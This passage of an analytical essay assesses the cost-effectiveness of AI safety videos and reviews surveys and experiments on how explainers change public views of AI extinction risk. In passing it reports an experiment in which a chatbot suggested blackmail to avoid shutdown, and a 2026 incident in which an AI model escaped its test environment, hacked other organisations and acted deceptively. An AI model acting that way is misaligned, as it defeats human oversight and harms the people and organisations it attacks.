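Abramovitch compared these results with three ways of paying for attention. Paying people the average world income, about $6 an hour, to watch would buy 10 viewer-minutes per dollar. Promoting an existing video on YouTube costs about 3 cents for 15 seconds, or about 8 viewer-minutes per dollar. A 30-second advertisement at the 2025 Super Bowl would have cost $8 million and reached 120 million Americans, which also comes to about 8. None of these prices includes the cost of making the video.

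The figures of 8 and 150 to 300 are not directly comparable, because only the second includes quality scores. Without the scores, Miles's channel got about four times as many viewer-minutes per dollar as the Super Bowl advertisement. With them, it did about 16 times as well, because Abramovitch gave the advertisement's American viewers a 3 and Miles's viewers a 12. A higher score for Miles's audience is reasonable, since people choose to watch him but don't choose to watch an advertisement, but no data support a ratio of exactly four. A big success can beat advertising even without quality scores, as the AI 2027 film did with more than 500 viewer-minutes per dollar on Messinger's later figures.

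### The dispute over Trazzi's short videos

Trazzi posts clips on TikTok, mostly from other people's interviews. The ranking gave these clips 18 viewer-minutes per dollar, which he recalculated as 389. He called both numbers quality-adjusted, but in his later calculations he treats the 18 as plain viewer-minutes, which also fits the costs he quotes. Abramovitch had counted $24,000 in costs, while Trazzi counted only the $8,000 he had earned in four weeks of a Manifund grant. He also corrected the viewing figure, which was too low by a factor of about seven to ten because Abramovitch had estimated it from views and average length.

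Abramovitch refused to change the cost and said it should be $26,000, because Trazzi had been posting clips for 13 weeks and his grant application had valued his time at $2,000 a week. Abramovitch said he had counted unpaid time for every creator, because that time has other uses and most people will eventually want to be paid. Otherwise creators could improve their cost-effectiveness for a while by not paying themselves. Trazzi accepted the $26,000 but insisted on his viewing figure of 4.15 million minutes, which he had added up by hand. Abramovitch was right about the cost and Trazzi was right about the viewing time, and together their numbers give 160 viewer-minutes per dollar.

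They still disagreed about quality. Abramovitch had given the clips a total score of 0.1, which makes them worth 16 QAVM per dollar. Trazzi first gave them 2.0, or about 320. That score included 0.9 for fidelity, and another reader couldn't imagine anything on TikTok deserving that, since most people there are idly scrolling. Trazzi agreed that 0.9 was too high and halved it, which brought the estimate down to 160 QAVM per dollar. So depending only on the quality score, the same clips can rank far below the good channels, among them or slightly above them.

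Trazzi's longer videos raised a similar problem. Abramovitch gave Trazzi's YouTube channel a score of 0.2, while Trazzi thought it deserved 2.7. Trazzi pointed out that his second most popular video was an interview with Miles, whose channel scored 60 times higher. The podcast *Cognitive Revolution* had also republished one of Trazzi's interviews, yet it scored 12 times higher than his channel. Different audiences could explain part of that twelvefold gap, but probably not all of it.

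### How much the scores decide

One commenter, Michael Dickens, recalculated the ranking without quality scores. He suspected that the hundredth minute someone watches matters far less than the first, so he ranked the channels by views per dollar. He also scored them by the geometric mean of views and viewer-minutes, each relative to the average channel. His table used Abramovitch's original estimates, before most of the corrections.

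| Channel | Views per dollar | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| Trazzi's TikTok | 217 | 0.85 |
| AI in Context (80,000 Hours) | 36 | 1.55 |
| AI Species | 35 | 1.52 |
| Future of Life Institute podcast | 35 | 1.06 |
| Cognitive Revolution | 23 | 1.02 |
| The AI Risk Network | 8 | 0.46 |
| Robert Miles | 7 | 0.21 |
| The Inside View (Trazzi's YouTube channel) | 7 | 0.27 |
| Rational Animations | 5 | 0.16 |
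| Doom Debates | 1 | 0.06 |

Trazzi's clips come first by views and fifth on the combined score. Miles is in the bottom half on both, so his good result in the published ranking depends heavily on his audience score of 12. Rational Animations, which makes animated explainers, came eighth with or without the scores because it had spent about $4.4 million, more than all the other channels combined.

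Abramovitch raised Miles's score after hearing how many people around AI safety watched him. But a donor needs to know what share of Miles's viewers might work on AI safety, and neither Abramovitch's informal poll nor the career surveys can show that.

Drew Spartz, who runs AI Species, suggested using advertising rates as a more objective measure of audience quality. He said that advertisers pay 10 to 100 times less per view for short videos than for long ones, and that short-form creators find it hard to get viewers to buy or join anything. Both points are useful evidence about influence over shoppers, but advertisers would pay more to reach a property developer than a poor computer science student at MIT, and Abramovitch said he would rather reach the student.

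The ranking may also undervalue short clips, because they can lead people to longer videos. In *Why I'm posting AI safety related clips on TikTok*, Trazzi remembers the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel saying that 30% of his podcast's growth came from short-form video. If that is typical, someone may watch a clip for a few seconds and then go on to watch several hours of a podcast, and the ranking credits those hours to the podcast.

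### What the next dollar buys

Abramovitch acknowledged that he had measured average cost-effectiveness and that the effect of additional money would be a better guide. A donor's money can only affect future videos, and its effect can differ a great deal from the average. For example, a grant to an established creator might pay for an editor and twice as many videos, or it might replace income that the creator would have found elsewhere.

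Subtracting a channel's income from its costs makes this problem worse. Abramovitch put the costs of Cognitive Revolution at $750,000 over two years and its revenue at $500,000, leaving a net cost of $250,000. If sponsors had paid another $240,000, the net cost would have been $10,000 and the channel would have looked 25 times as cost-effective with the same viewing. With $750,000 of revenue, the formula would divide by zero. Yet a podcast that covers its costs needs donations least, as Abramovitch noticed when he wrote that it "somewhat breaks my formulas".

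The ranking also compares new channels with old ones. Liron Shapira, host of Doom Debates, objected that a channel spends heavily in its first year on an audience it will have for much longer. Other creators also wanted credit for future growth, but Abramovitch declined because he thought everyone would be optimistic about their own channel. Dickens suggested trusting a channel's average more if it had published more videos. That would have been wise for AI in Context, which was ranked on a single film, because its second film cost more than three times as much per hour of viewing.

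The ranking leaves out people who tried and failed, so it can overstate what a donor would get from funding new channels. If ten creators each spend $20,000, and one gets 200 viewer-minutes per dollar while the other nine reach almost nobody, the group averages about 20 viewer-minutes per dollar.

### Watching and learning

Lucia, a reader on the EA Forum, objected that the calculation measures how much people watch rather than any change in the world. Another reader compared viewer-minutes to the number of bed nets a malaria charity hands out. Health charities can estimate how many deaths the nets prevent because researchers have run trials, but nobody has a comparable estimate for an hour of AI safety video.

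Martin Percy, who makes interactive training videos, wrote that YouTube gives creators no data on whether viewers understood anything, and that "cost per view" would be a more accurate title for the ranking. He proposed putting questions into the videos. In his own workshops, the share of participants who thought AI would matter as much as the evolution of humans rose from about 10% to 40%. These figures come from a before-and-after survey of opinions, so they don't measure understanding either, but creators could use the same technique to ask viewers to explain an argument.

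A student at Berkeley proposed to relate QAVM to how well viewers understand the videos. The student requested $14,800 on Manifund to hold eight watch parties of ten people each and have three raters and four experts judge the content. The plan would have collected comprehension data that the ranking lacks, but ten people are too few to measure how well a single video is understood. If half of them understood it, the true share among similar viewers could easily be anywhere from 20% to 80%. No results seem to have appeared.

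### Counting actions

Trazzi's *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* (2025) keeps the three quality scores but replaces minutes with actions. He noticed that Abramovitch, when defending long videos, kept mentioning career changes, protests and letters to the government. If those are the goal, Trazzi argued, the evaluator should count them. His formula multiplies views by the three scores and by three new factors:

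- the number of viewers who do what the video asks, divided by views;
- neglectedness, meaning whether the video fills a gap in the supply of AI safety videos;
- originality.

Trazzi's main example is a video by the channel Siliconversations about emailing politicians with a tool from ControlAI, a campaign group. It led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, a rate of at least 2.5%. A Rational Animations video made with ControlAI had about 18 times as many views but, from what Trazzi heard from people at both organisations, led to far fewer emails. Siliconversations, the smaller channel, had spent its whole video asking viewers to email politicians.

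This is better evidence of an effect than most career surveys provide, because few of those viewers would have sent the same email that week without the video. But sending an email takes 17 seconds, according to the video, and may show little understanding. A ranking by emails would also give no credit to a video that doesn't ask viewers to do anything, even if it teaches alignment well. Trazzi conceded that counting immediate actions could be short-sighted when a video may be the first step in a career change that takes years.

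He therefore preferred to compare creators who do the same job. Short clips introduce people to the subject, some longer videos persuade them to act, and technical podcasts inform people already in the field. A donor would find the stage where the most people drop out and fund the best creator there. The donor then wouldn't need to decide how many TikTok views equal one podcast, but would still have to divide the money between stages.

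The originality factor would count against Trazzi's clips. He gave the example of *Writing Doom*, a 27-minute film about superintelligence that Suzy Shepherd wrote and, he believed, made for under $20,000. Someone who has seen five videos about AI 2027 may learn more from her film than from a sixth. With 507,000 views and a third of the film watched on average, it would get about 228 viewer-minutes per dollar at a cost of $20,000.

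### Fellowships and grants

Abramovitch added some data after publication, and both Trazzi and Dickens made their own versions of the ranking, but a full revision doesn't seem to have followed. Abramovitch had planned to extend the method to books, articles and podcasts, and eventually to research and policy work. In April 2026 Chen wrote, under Trazzi's original question, that Manifund was not preparing any more pieces. He had earlier suggested that such rankings are rare because few people can do the analysis well, and because it takes thick skin to publish criticism of people one knows in a small field.

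Mox, the co-working space where Abramovitch had asked people about their favourite creators, used the estimates to promote a paid three-month fellowship for 20 video makers. It advertised the programme as "attention arbitrage", with about 120 viewer-minutes per dollar. That figure came from existing channels, and beginners would probably do worse. Mox also wrote that Miles had inspired "dozens of career changes", but Abramovitch had reported hearing of three.

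Chen then co-founded the smaller Frame Fellowship. According to *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety* (2026), Frame chose 11 fellows from more than 150 applicants for an eight-week programme in San Francisco from January to March 2026. They made over 260 pieces of content with an estimated 7 million views, or about 27,000 per piece, and 60% of the fellows received further funding or contracts. Some of those views were of content that had little to do with alignment. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) reports that fellows had to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society, a topic that could include automation at work.

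Frame's programme lead, Akshyae Singh, has also used cost per thousand views, a simpler measure than QAVM. In a Manifund proposal, he offered 11 to 14 million views from 100 creators for $55,000, or about $3.90 to $5 per thousand. He compared this with $10 to $30 for ordinary advertising. Views are easier to check than quality scores, but someone who scrolls past after three seconds may count as much as someone who watches to the end.

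Larger funders have entered the field too. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, had funded 30 projects by April 2026 and planned to spend $100,000 a month, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. On its *Digital Media Accelerator* page, the Institute says it is looking for creators who already have a following or have ideas for reaching new audiences. ControlAI has paid established channels, and one collaboration reached 1.6 million views. All the videos on ControlAI's own channel in 2025 and 2026 had just over 8,000 views in total. One commenter on the ranking expected it to be a useful comparison for applications to the EA Infrastructure Fund, but no funder seems to have said publicly that the ranking led it to make a grant.

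Paying for views gives creators a reason to choose the most alarming true detail. Spartz told an audience at a Frame event that his video about an Anthropic experiment, in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down, had done poorly at first. He found a detail in the research paper that let him replace "blackmail" with "murder" in the title, and the video then got 10 million views. An evaluator could lower the fidelity score for a misleading title, but the score would have to fall by a factor of a hundred to cancel out a hundredfold rise in viewing.

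Frame's second group has 14 fellows and runs from 7 September to 15 November 2026. *Meet the Fellows* (2026) lists selection criteria that include communication skills, expertise and past involvement in AI safety, and how much applicants would benefit from being in San Francisco. The last criterion is the most relevant to what the fellowship adds, which is hard to tell from view counts because some fellows had long been reaching millions of people before they joined.

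## Articles, talks and messages tested on the public

Several researchers have tested how explainers affect public opinion, by paying people to read or watch something about AI risk or by questioning the audience at a talk. Most found that people were more worried afterwards. They disagree about whether talking about extinction gets people to act.

### News articles and videos

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation that informs the public about existential risk, began testing news coverage in December 2022. *Paper summary*, an account of Alexia Georgiadis's research there, describes ten surveys of 50 people each, all American or Dutch. Everyone in a survey saw the same article or video about AI and human extinction. Before and after seeing it, they estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction within a century. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos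 had a larger effect than articles.

Participants also listed the three events they thought most likely to cause extinction. The Observatory counted someone's awareness as raised if AI appeared on their list for the first time or moved higher. By this measure, awareness rose in 40% of participants overall, ranging from 26% to 64% depending on the article or video. This is weaker evidence than the change in the average estimate, because someone who has just read about AI and extinction may list AI simply because they remember it.

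The Existential Risk Observatory tested seven more items on 350 Americans in April 2023 and reported the results in *AI x risk in the news*. An article by Yudkowsky in *Time* raised the average estimate of the likelihood of extinction by 11 percentage points, the most of the seven. A Fox News article and a second *Time* article raised it by about 4. Participants also rated their concern from 0 to 10, and the average rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points.

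The Observatory suggests that coverage works better when people trust the outlet. More than 80% of participants had some trust in *The Economist*, CNBC, CNN or *Time*, compared with 55% to 62% for Fox News, whose article and video did worst on concern. But trust in the outlet can't explain why one *Time* article moved estimates nearly three times as far as the other. The text may matter more than the outlet, though with 50 readers per item, some of the gap could be due to chance.

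Neither study had a comparison group, so we don't know how much of the change came from the coverage. The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. One commenter on the first study warned that Prolific's users are unusually educated and liberal, and that 74% of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump.

### The talk at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He presented the case for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin both drew out Soares's case and raised counterarguments. He asked, for example, whether language models might be easier to align than earlier kinds of AI, since they learn from human writing and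 may understand human goals better.

Kestin and Soares report the audience's answers in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Of about 180 people who attended, 89 filled in both questionnaires. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming that AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 didn't change it. People who knew little about the subject moved most:

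| Prior familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 0 | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 12 | 3 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 1 | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0 | 2 | −4 |

One other person had heard nothing about the subject before. The drop among self-described experts comes from two people, so it could easily be chance.

Chance does not plausibly explain 29 rises and six falls. Kestin and Soares give a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1, meaning the result is 3,734 times as likely under the best-fitting hypothesis as it would be if rises and falls were equally likely. This overstates the evidence somewhat, because they could pick that hypothesis only after seeing the data. If every possible probability of a rise had been equally likely beforehand, the ratio would be about 590 to 1, which is still very strong evidence.

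It is harder to say what caused the rise, because there was no comparison group and some people may have felt pressure to give a higher estimate after the talk. Anonymous polling reduces that pressure but, as Kestin and Soares acknowledge, can't remove it.

The audience was also far from typical. Its average estimate before the talk was about three times the 16.2% average in a 2023 survey of AI researchers, although respondents to that survey weren't asked to assume that companies would be unimpeded. Before Soares spoke, 93% of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024.

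Forty people answered only the first questionnaire, and some of them may have left because the talk bored or annoyed them. If nobody outside the matched group raised their estimate, the talk persuaded about 16% of those who came, not 33%.

The larger effect on newcomers is plausible, since they had more to learn. But people rated their prior familiarity only after the talk, and they may have rated it lower if they found the argument new and alarming, or higher if it left them unmoved. Asking the question before the talk would have prevented this.

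Average confidence also rose, by 0.3 on a five-point scale and by 0.8 among people with little familiarity. Kestin and Soares note that people who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident, which they interpret as a sign that people had updated their beliefs. But an eloquent speaker would produce the same pattern in people who couldn't repeat the argument an hour later.

Soares was measuring the effect of his own talk about his book, and Kestin had moderated it. They describe most of the study's weaknesses, and there is no particular reason to doubt their figures. The bigger problem is that speakers are more likely to survey an audience and publish the result when they expect the talk to persuade people, so talks that changed nobody's mind may go unreported.

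### Comparing one text with another

Noah Wilson, who had taken one of BlueDot's courses, randomly gave 100 Americans one of four short texts about catastrophic risk and asked how it had changed their concern. They took about three minutes, and 79% said they were more concerned, including 21% who were much more concerned. The random assignment helps only in comparing the four texts with each other, because every participant was given one.

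Wilson concludes that influencing people's views of AI risk is highly tractable, but his study can't show this. All the participants read about AI risk, so there was no comparison group that read about something else. Asking people whether a text has changed their minds also encourages them to say yes, and 20 of the participants were Wilson's friends and family.

Wilson also cites a medium effect size (Cohen's *f* of 0.228) as evidence that the texts shifted concern, but that figure measures how much the results for the four texts differed from each other. It would be zero if all four had raised concern by the same amount, however large.

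Random assignment allowed a fair comparison between the texts, but each text had only 25 readers. A story about gradually losing control to AI raised concern most. The text that raised it least explained why AI systems pursue goals literally and why they would seek resources and avoid being switched off. The differences were not statistically significant. If a larger study confirmed them, the text that explained the most about alignment would be the least alarming, and an organisation choosing texts by their effect on concern would drop it.

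Counterarguments seem to make a considerable difference. The research group AI Impacts surveyed about 570 people on arguments about AI risk. According to a machine-written summary, PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*, people who also saw counterarguments lowered their estimates of existential risk more often than they raised them. Without counterarguments, people were slightly more likely to raise their estimates, and the average increase was 1.3%. This agrees with Greenwald's foreign-aid experiment. The Harvard audience also heard counterarguments and still moved towards Soares's view, but he was there to answer them.

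In the same survey, people's estimates and how much they changed depended on whether people answered with a text box, a slider or buttons. The Observatory asked for a percentage, while Kestin and Soares offered seven ranges, so the two rises of between six and seven points aren't directly comparable.

### Fear and hope

Johanna, a master's student at Oxford, ran a larger experiment with a comparison group. She randomly divided 1,200 Americans into four groups. One got no article, and the other three each read a different version of an article saying that AI was advancing rapidly and could lead to catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. The fear version covered only the risks, the hope version emphasised promising work to reduce them, and the mixed version moved from fear to hope.

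The fear article raised people's assessment of existential risk most, followed by the mixed article and then the hope article. On a scale from 1 to 7, 2% of the group that read nothing called the risk extremely high, compared with 9% of the group that read the fear article. If the groups were equal in size, that is about 6 and 27 people, and the true difference is probably between 3 and 11 percentage points. The share who called the risk extremely low fell by two-thirds.

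All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Support was highest after the hope article, but the differences between the articles were not significant. The fear article had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause in some AI development. The EA Forum's automatic summary of her post overstates the hope article's result by saying that a hopeful appeal "creates greater support for AI regulation". Peters and Chin-Yee found this kind of overstatement in machine summaries.

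This study had a control group, so it is stronger evidence than the before-and-after surveys are that an article can change what people say about AI risk. It is weaker evidence about emotions, because it used only one article of each kind. A reader who runs the Existential Risk Observatory's own research asked whether something other than the emotion could explain the differences. For instance, people found the fear article less credible, which seems to have reduced its effect. Using five fearful and five hopeful articles would have made it easier to separate the effect of the tone from that of the particular text.

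This was a first study, done over one summer. Johanna says she tested too many things without firm hypotheses and had trouble choosing the statistical analysis, so some of the smaller findings may be false positives. The effect on risk perception is less likely to be a false positive, because every measure of existential risk showed the same pattern.

Field's reading experiment on machine-learning researchers found no significant effect, but it had about 22 readers per text, while Johanna had about 300. Johanna also recruited members of the public, who had probably thought less about the subject than the researchers had.

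### Whether extinction distracts from present harms

Critics of the existential-risk argument often say that it draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, misinformation and job losses. If so, explainers about extinction could do harm even when they succeed. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the critics' claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three experiments with 10,800 people in total, all American except for 1,500 Britons in the second.

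The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions, one group about AI's existential risks, one about its immediate risks and one about its benefits. The control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the groups would differ in subject but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much impact they would have.

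The table gives the effect of the existential headlines compared with no headlines. An asterisk marks results that were still statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of tests they ran.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| The same (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
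| The same (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Reading about extinction made people think AI somewhat more capable of causing it, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It didn't consistently make them less worried about immediate harms. Worry rose in the first study and fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale in the second, though that drop narrowly missed significance after the adjustment. The third study, which was larger, found no such drop, and its result is compatible with a fall of at most about 0.2 points.

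In every group in the third study, people rated existential harm as less likely than immediate harm and AI as less capable of causing it, though they thought the two would have about the same impact. The headlines raised concern about existential harm, but it remained lower than concern about immediate harm.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, takes the study as proof that the distraction claim is false. It notes that Hoes described existential risk as "sci-fi doom" when she announced the result, so any bias she had was against the people the result helped. That is a fair reason to trust the finding, but the experiments only tested whether individuals worry less about one thing after reading about another. A person can rate both worries higher, while a government with one AI bill to pass, or a newspaper with one front page, has to choose between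 them.

The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's result is evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make well-documented social and environmental harms less visible.

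### Extinction against jobs and children

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a Seismic Foundation survey of 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. The team wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the messages at random, and the respondent chose the most and least compelling, a method called maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff.

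Jobs scored highest and children second. Existential risk scored lowest overall and came last or second to last in most demographic groups. Among people aged 18 to 24, it came fourth of six. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that existential risk is "not an effective theme for engaging the public".

Many people rate everything on a questionnaire highly, but forcing them to choose shows what they care about more. With 60 messages per respondent, each message appeared about 3,500 times, so the order of the themes is unlikely to be due to sampling error.

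But a MaxDiff score is relative, so one of the six themes has to come last even if all of them work. Suppose 2 in 100 people would sign a petition without seeing any message, 8 would sign after a message about jobs, and 5 would sign after one about extinction. The extinction message would more than double signatures but still rank below the jobs message. To find out whether a message has any effect, researchers need a group that sees no message, as in Johanna's experiment.

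Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to identify the messages that would make people most likely to sign a petition or contact their representative, but they measured what people found compelling and didn't count signatures or letters. Participants in their focus groups cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Jobs, the theme that scored highest, may therefore be a poor way to get people to write to a politician.

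Three messages per theme is also a small sample. One message, about an AI therapist that made its user "doubt what's even real anymore", was unpopular enough to pull down the average for mental health. Without it, people chose that theme as best and worst about equally often. Other messages about losing control of AI might have done better than the three tested, but the choice of messages could explain that theme's last place only if all three were unusually bad.

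### Why extinction might fail to mobilise people

Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons to expect warnings about extinction to fail. People avoid reminders of their own death, and may cling harder to their existing beliefs when reminded of it. They underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario like AI 2027 feels unrealistic. They also find it hard to engage with dangers unconnected to their own lives, such as an AI takeover, which nobody has experienced.

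These ideas come from research on other subjects, and Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge a lack of direct evidence that they apply to AI. The experiments on AI give little support to the first idea. If warnings of death made people defensive, the fear article should have lowered readers' assessment of the risk or left it unchanged, but it raised that assessment more than the other two articles did. The article also slightly increased their intention to read and talk about the subject. But readers found it less credible, which could be a mild form of the same defensiveness.

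Their other evidence is that three years of prominent warnings have not produced a mass movement. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low, with a small peak after hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement about extinction risk in May 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported on the suicide of a teenager who had confided in a chatbot. Searches follow the news, so this comparison shows that the teenager's death attracted more attention than the statement. It doesn't show how many people would have called for regulation without the warnings.

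Warnings changed beliefs in some studies but came last in another test. These results are consistent, because people can believe in a risk without making it a priority. Kestin and Soares cite a poll from July 2023 in which 70% of American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Three months earlier, when the Observatory asked Americans to name the most likely causes of human extinction, only about 12% mentioned AI. Many people will accept the idea when someone suggests it but don't think of it themselves, and people seldom campaign about something they don't think of.

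Raising someone's estimate of the chance of extinction from 13% to 20% doesn't make extinction more urgent to them than their job, because hardly anyone sets political priorities by multiplying probabilities. Wilson cites a 2023 survey by Rethink Priorities in which 67% of Americans thought AI was at least moderately likely to become more intelligent than people, but 72% worried about AI little or not at all.

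An explainer's purpose determines which result matters more. A campaign that needs millions of voters should care what the average person finds compelling. Field-building needs only a few recruits, so a film that inspired one viewer in 10,000 to become a safety researcher could be a great success even if it came last in a MaxDiff test. Recruitment is aimed at unusual people. Trippenbach and colleagues remark in a footnote that people already in AI safety were moved by warnings of mortal danger and may be unusual in that respect.

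### Leading with everyday harms

Trippenbach and colleagues are themselves worried about extinction. They hope that pressure over jobs and children will lead to policies that also reduce catastrophic risks, such as safety testing before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. They compare this to environmental policy, where separate concerns about air quality, wildlife and energy eventually came together. They accept that this might not happen and that governments could stop at age limits for chatbots.

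A rule requiring developers to test models before release could cover both advice to vulnerable teenagers and attempts to escape human control, but only if someone who understands the second problem helps to write it. Everyday messages don't give people that understanding, because they don't explain alignment. A parent can, for example, support a ban on chatbot companions without having heard of alignment.

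Campaigners who think extinction is the main danger but talk only about jobs are hiding their reasons, and their supporters may feel misled when they find out. This matters less if the campaigners also care about jobs and say openly what else worries them.

It may be unnecessary to choose between talking about present problems and future catastrophe. In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious played messages about AI to groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show their reaction from moment to moment. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that one story in favour of safety rules worked with all the groups. It began with present problems, including jobs, data centres, harm to children and privacy. It then described how an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment, hacked other organisations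 and behaved deceptively during that summer's incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face. It turned to future catastrophe last.

Focus groups are too small to show how the public would respond, and like the MaxDiff test they record reactions rather than actions. But the order of that story answers Trippenbach and colleagues' objection that losing control of AI was too abstract because nothing like it had ever happened. They ran their test nine months before the Hugging Face incident, and a message about loss of control can now begin with an event people have seen on the news. Repeating the test with such a message would show whether existential risk came last because of the subject or because the examples were hypothetical.

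### What people learned and how long it lasted

These studies measured estimates, concern, support for policies and the appeal of messages, but none tested whether people understood why an AI system might be hard to control. The Observatory's list of likely causes of extinction is the closest to a test of knowledge because people have to come up with the causes themselves, but they can write "AI" without any idea how it would cause extinction.

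These studies also measured very little behaviour. Johanna asked whether people intended to look for more information or start a conversation within six months, but not whether they later did so. Hoes and Gilardi offered people a petition for responsible AI development to sign, which is closer to what campaigners want than any rating. Their main article doesn't report the result, but their data are public, so another researcher could check whether headlines about extinction produced more signatures than headlines about present harms.

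No one contacted the participants again, either. The Existential Risk Observatory has assumed that about half of the effect lasts. In an earlier report on its work, it cites research finding that 15–20% of readers change their opinion after reading a newspaper opinion piece, and that about half of these changes persist. The Observatory had placed two articles in Dutch newspapers with a claimed combined readership of about 1.2 million. On those figures, 90,000 to 120,000 people would have changed their minds permanently, but only if everyone who read the newspapers also read the articles.

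A newer study of persuasion in general suggests that much less than half of the effect lasts. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), people discussed an issue with an AI system or a skilled human persuader, and researchers questioned 2,782 of them again 5 to 10 months later. The human persuaders' effect on opinions fell from 7.3 percentage points immediately after the conversation to 0.4 points at the follow-up, too small to distinguish from zero. The AI system's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9.

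If the Observatory's 6.8-point rise faded at the same rates, between about 0.3 and 1 point would remain after ten months. It could fade more slowly, since continuing news coverage of AI risk may remind readers of the argument. It could also fade faster, because the participants read one article for a few minutes and nobody discussed it with them. Gates's follow-up of AI researchers found lasting effects in half of them, but these effects were self-reported and followed a conversation of at least 40 minutes about their own field.

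An effect that fades may still have value. If an article makes someone curious enough to take a course or subscribe to a channel, that person's later views will depend on what they learn there. A few such people will barely change the average across all readers.

### Public opinion in 2026

The Observatory has kept asking Americans its question about the causes of extinction. The Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* gives the share who named AI, robots or computers among their three answers:

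| Date | Share naming AI |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% |
| April 2023 | 12% |
| April 2024 | 15% |
| December 2025 | 24% |
| 2026, after the summer's incidents | 34% |

The latest survey had 300 participants from Prolific, so "34% of the US public" is too strong a claim. The Observatory calls the method rough and doesn't consider the 34% very meaningful on its own. The change over time is better evidence, if similar people answered each time. If the December 2025 survey was the same size, the 10-point rise since then could be anywhere from about 3 to 17 points. The Observatory also thinks awareness is now growing faster than in the previous two years, but calls this more speculative because it has so few surveys.

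Other measures had changed much less before 2026. Trippenbach and colleagues found that around 60% of people in various polls said they were concerned about losing control of AI, and that this figure was steady. In their own survey of five countries in June 2025, people ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. People may have started to think of the idea more readily without becoming more likely to express concern when asked.

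The Observatory attributes the latest increase to faster progress in AI and to what it calls the "rogue AI summer" and the media attention it brought. The increase between December 2022 and April 2023 coincided with the arrival of ChatGPT. In both periods, anyone who followed the news would have heard about AI, even without seeing an explainer. The steepest part of the rise did follow a film with 8.9 million views, a widely discussed book and new funding for people who make videos, but the timing alone does not show that explainers caused it.

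We can't tell from a rise in a national percentage whether the explainers caused most of it or almost none, because there is no comparable country where the incidents happened but nobody made the films. The incidents and the explainers probably also affect each other's audiences. News of an AI system breaking into other organisations' computers sends people to videos that explain how it could happen, and journalists who have read the explainers may be quicker to report such an incident as a sign of something worse.
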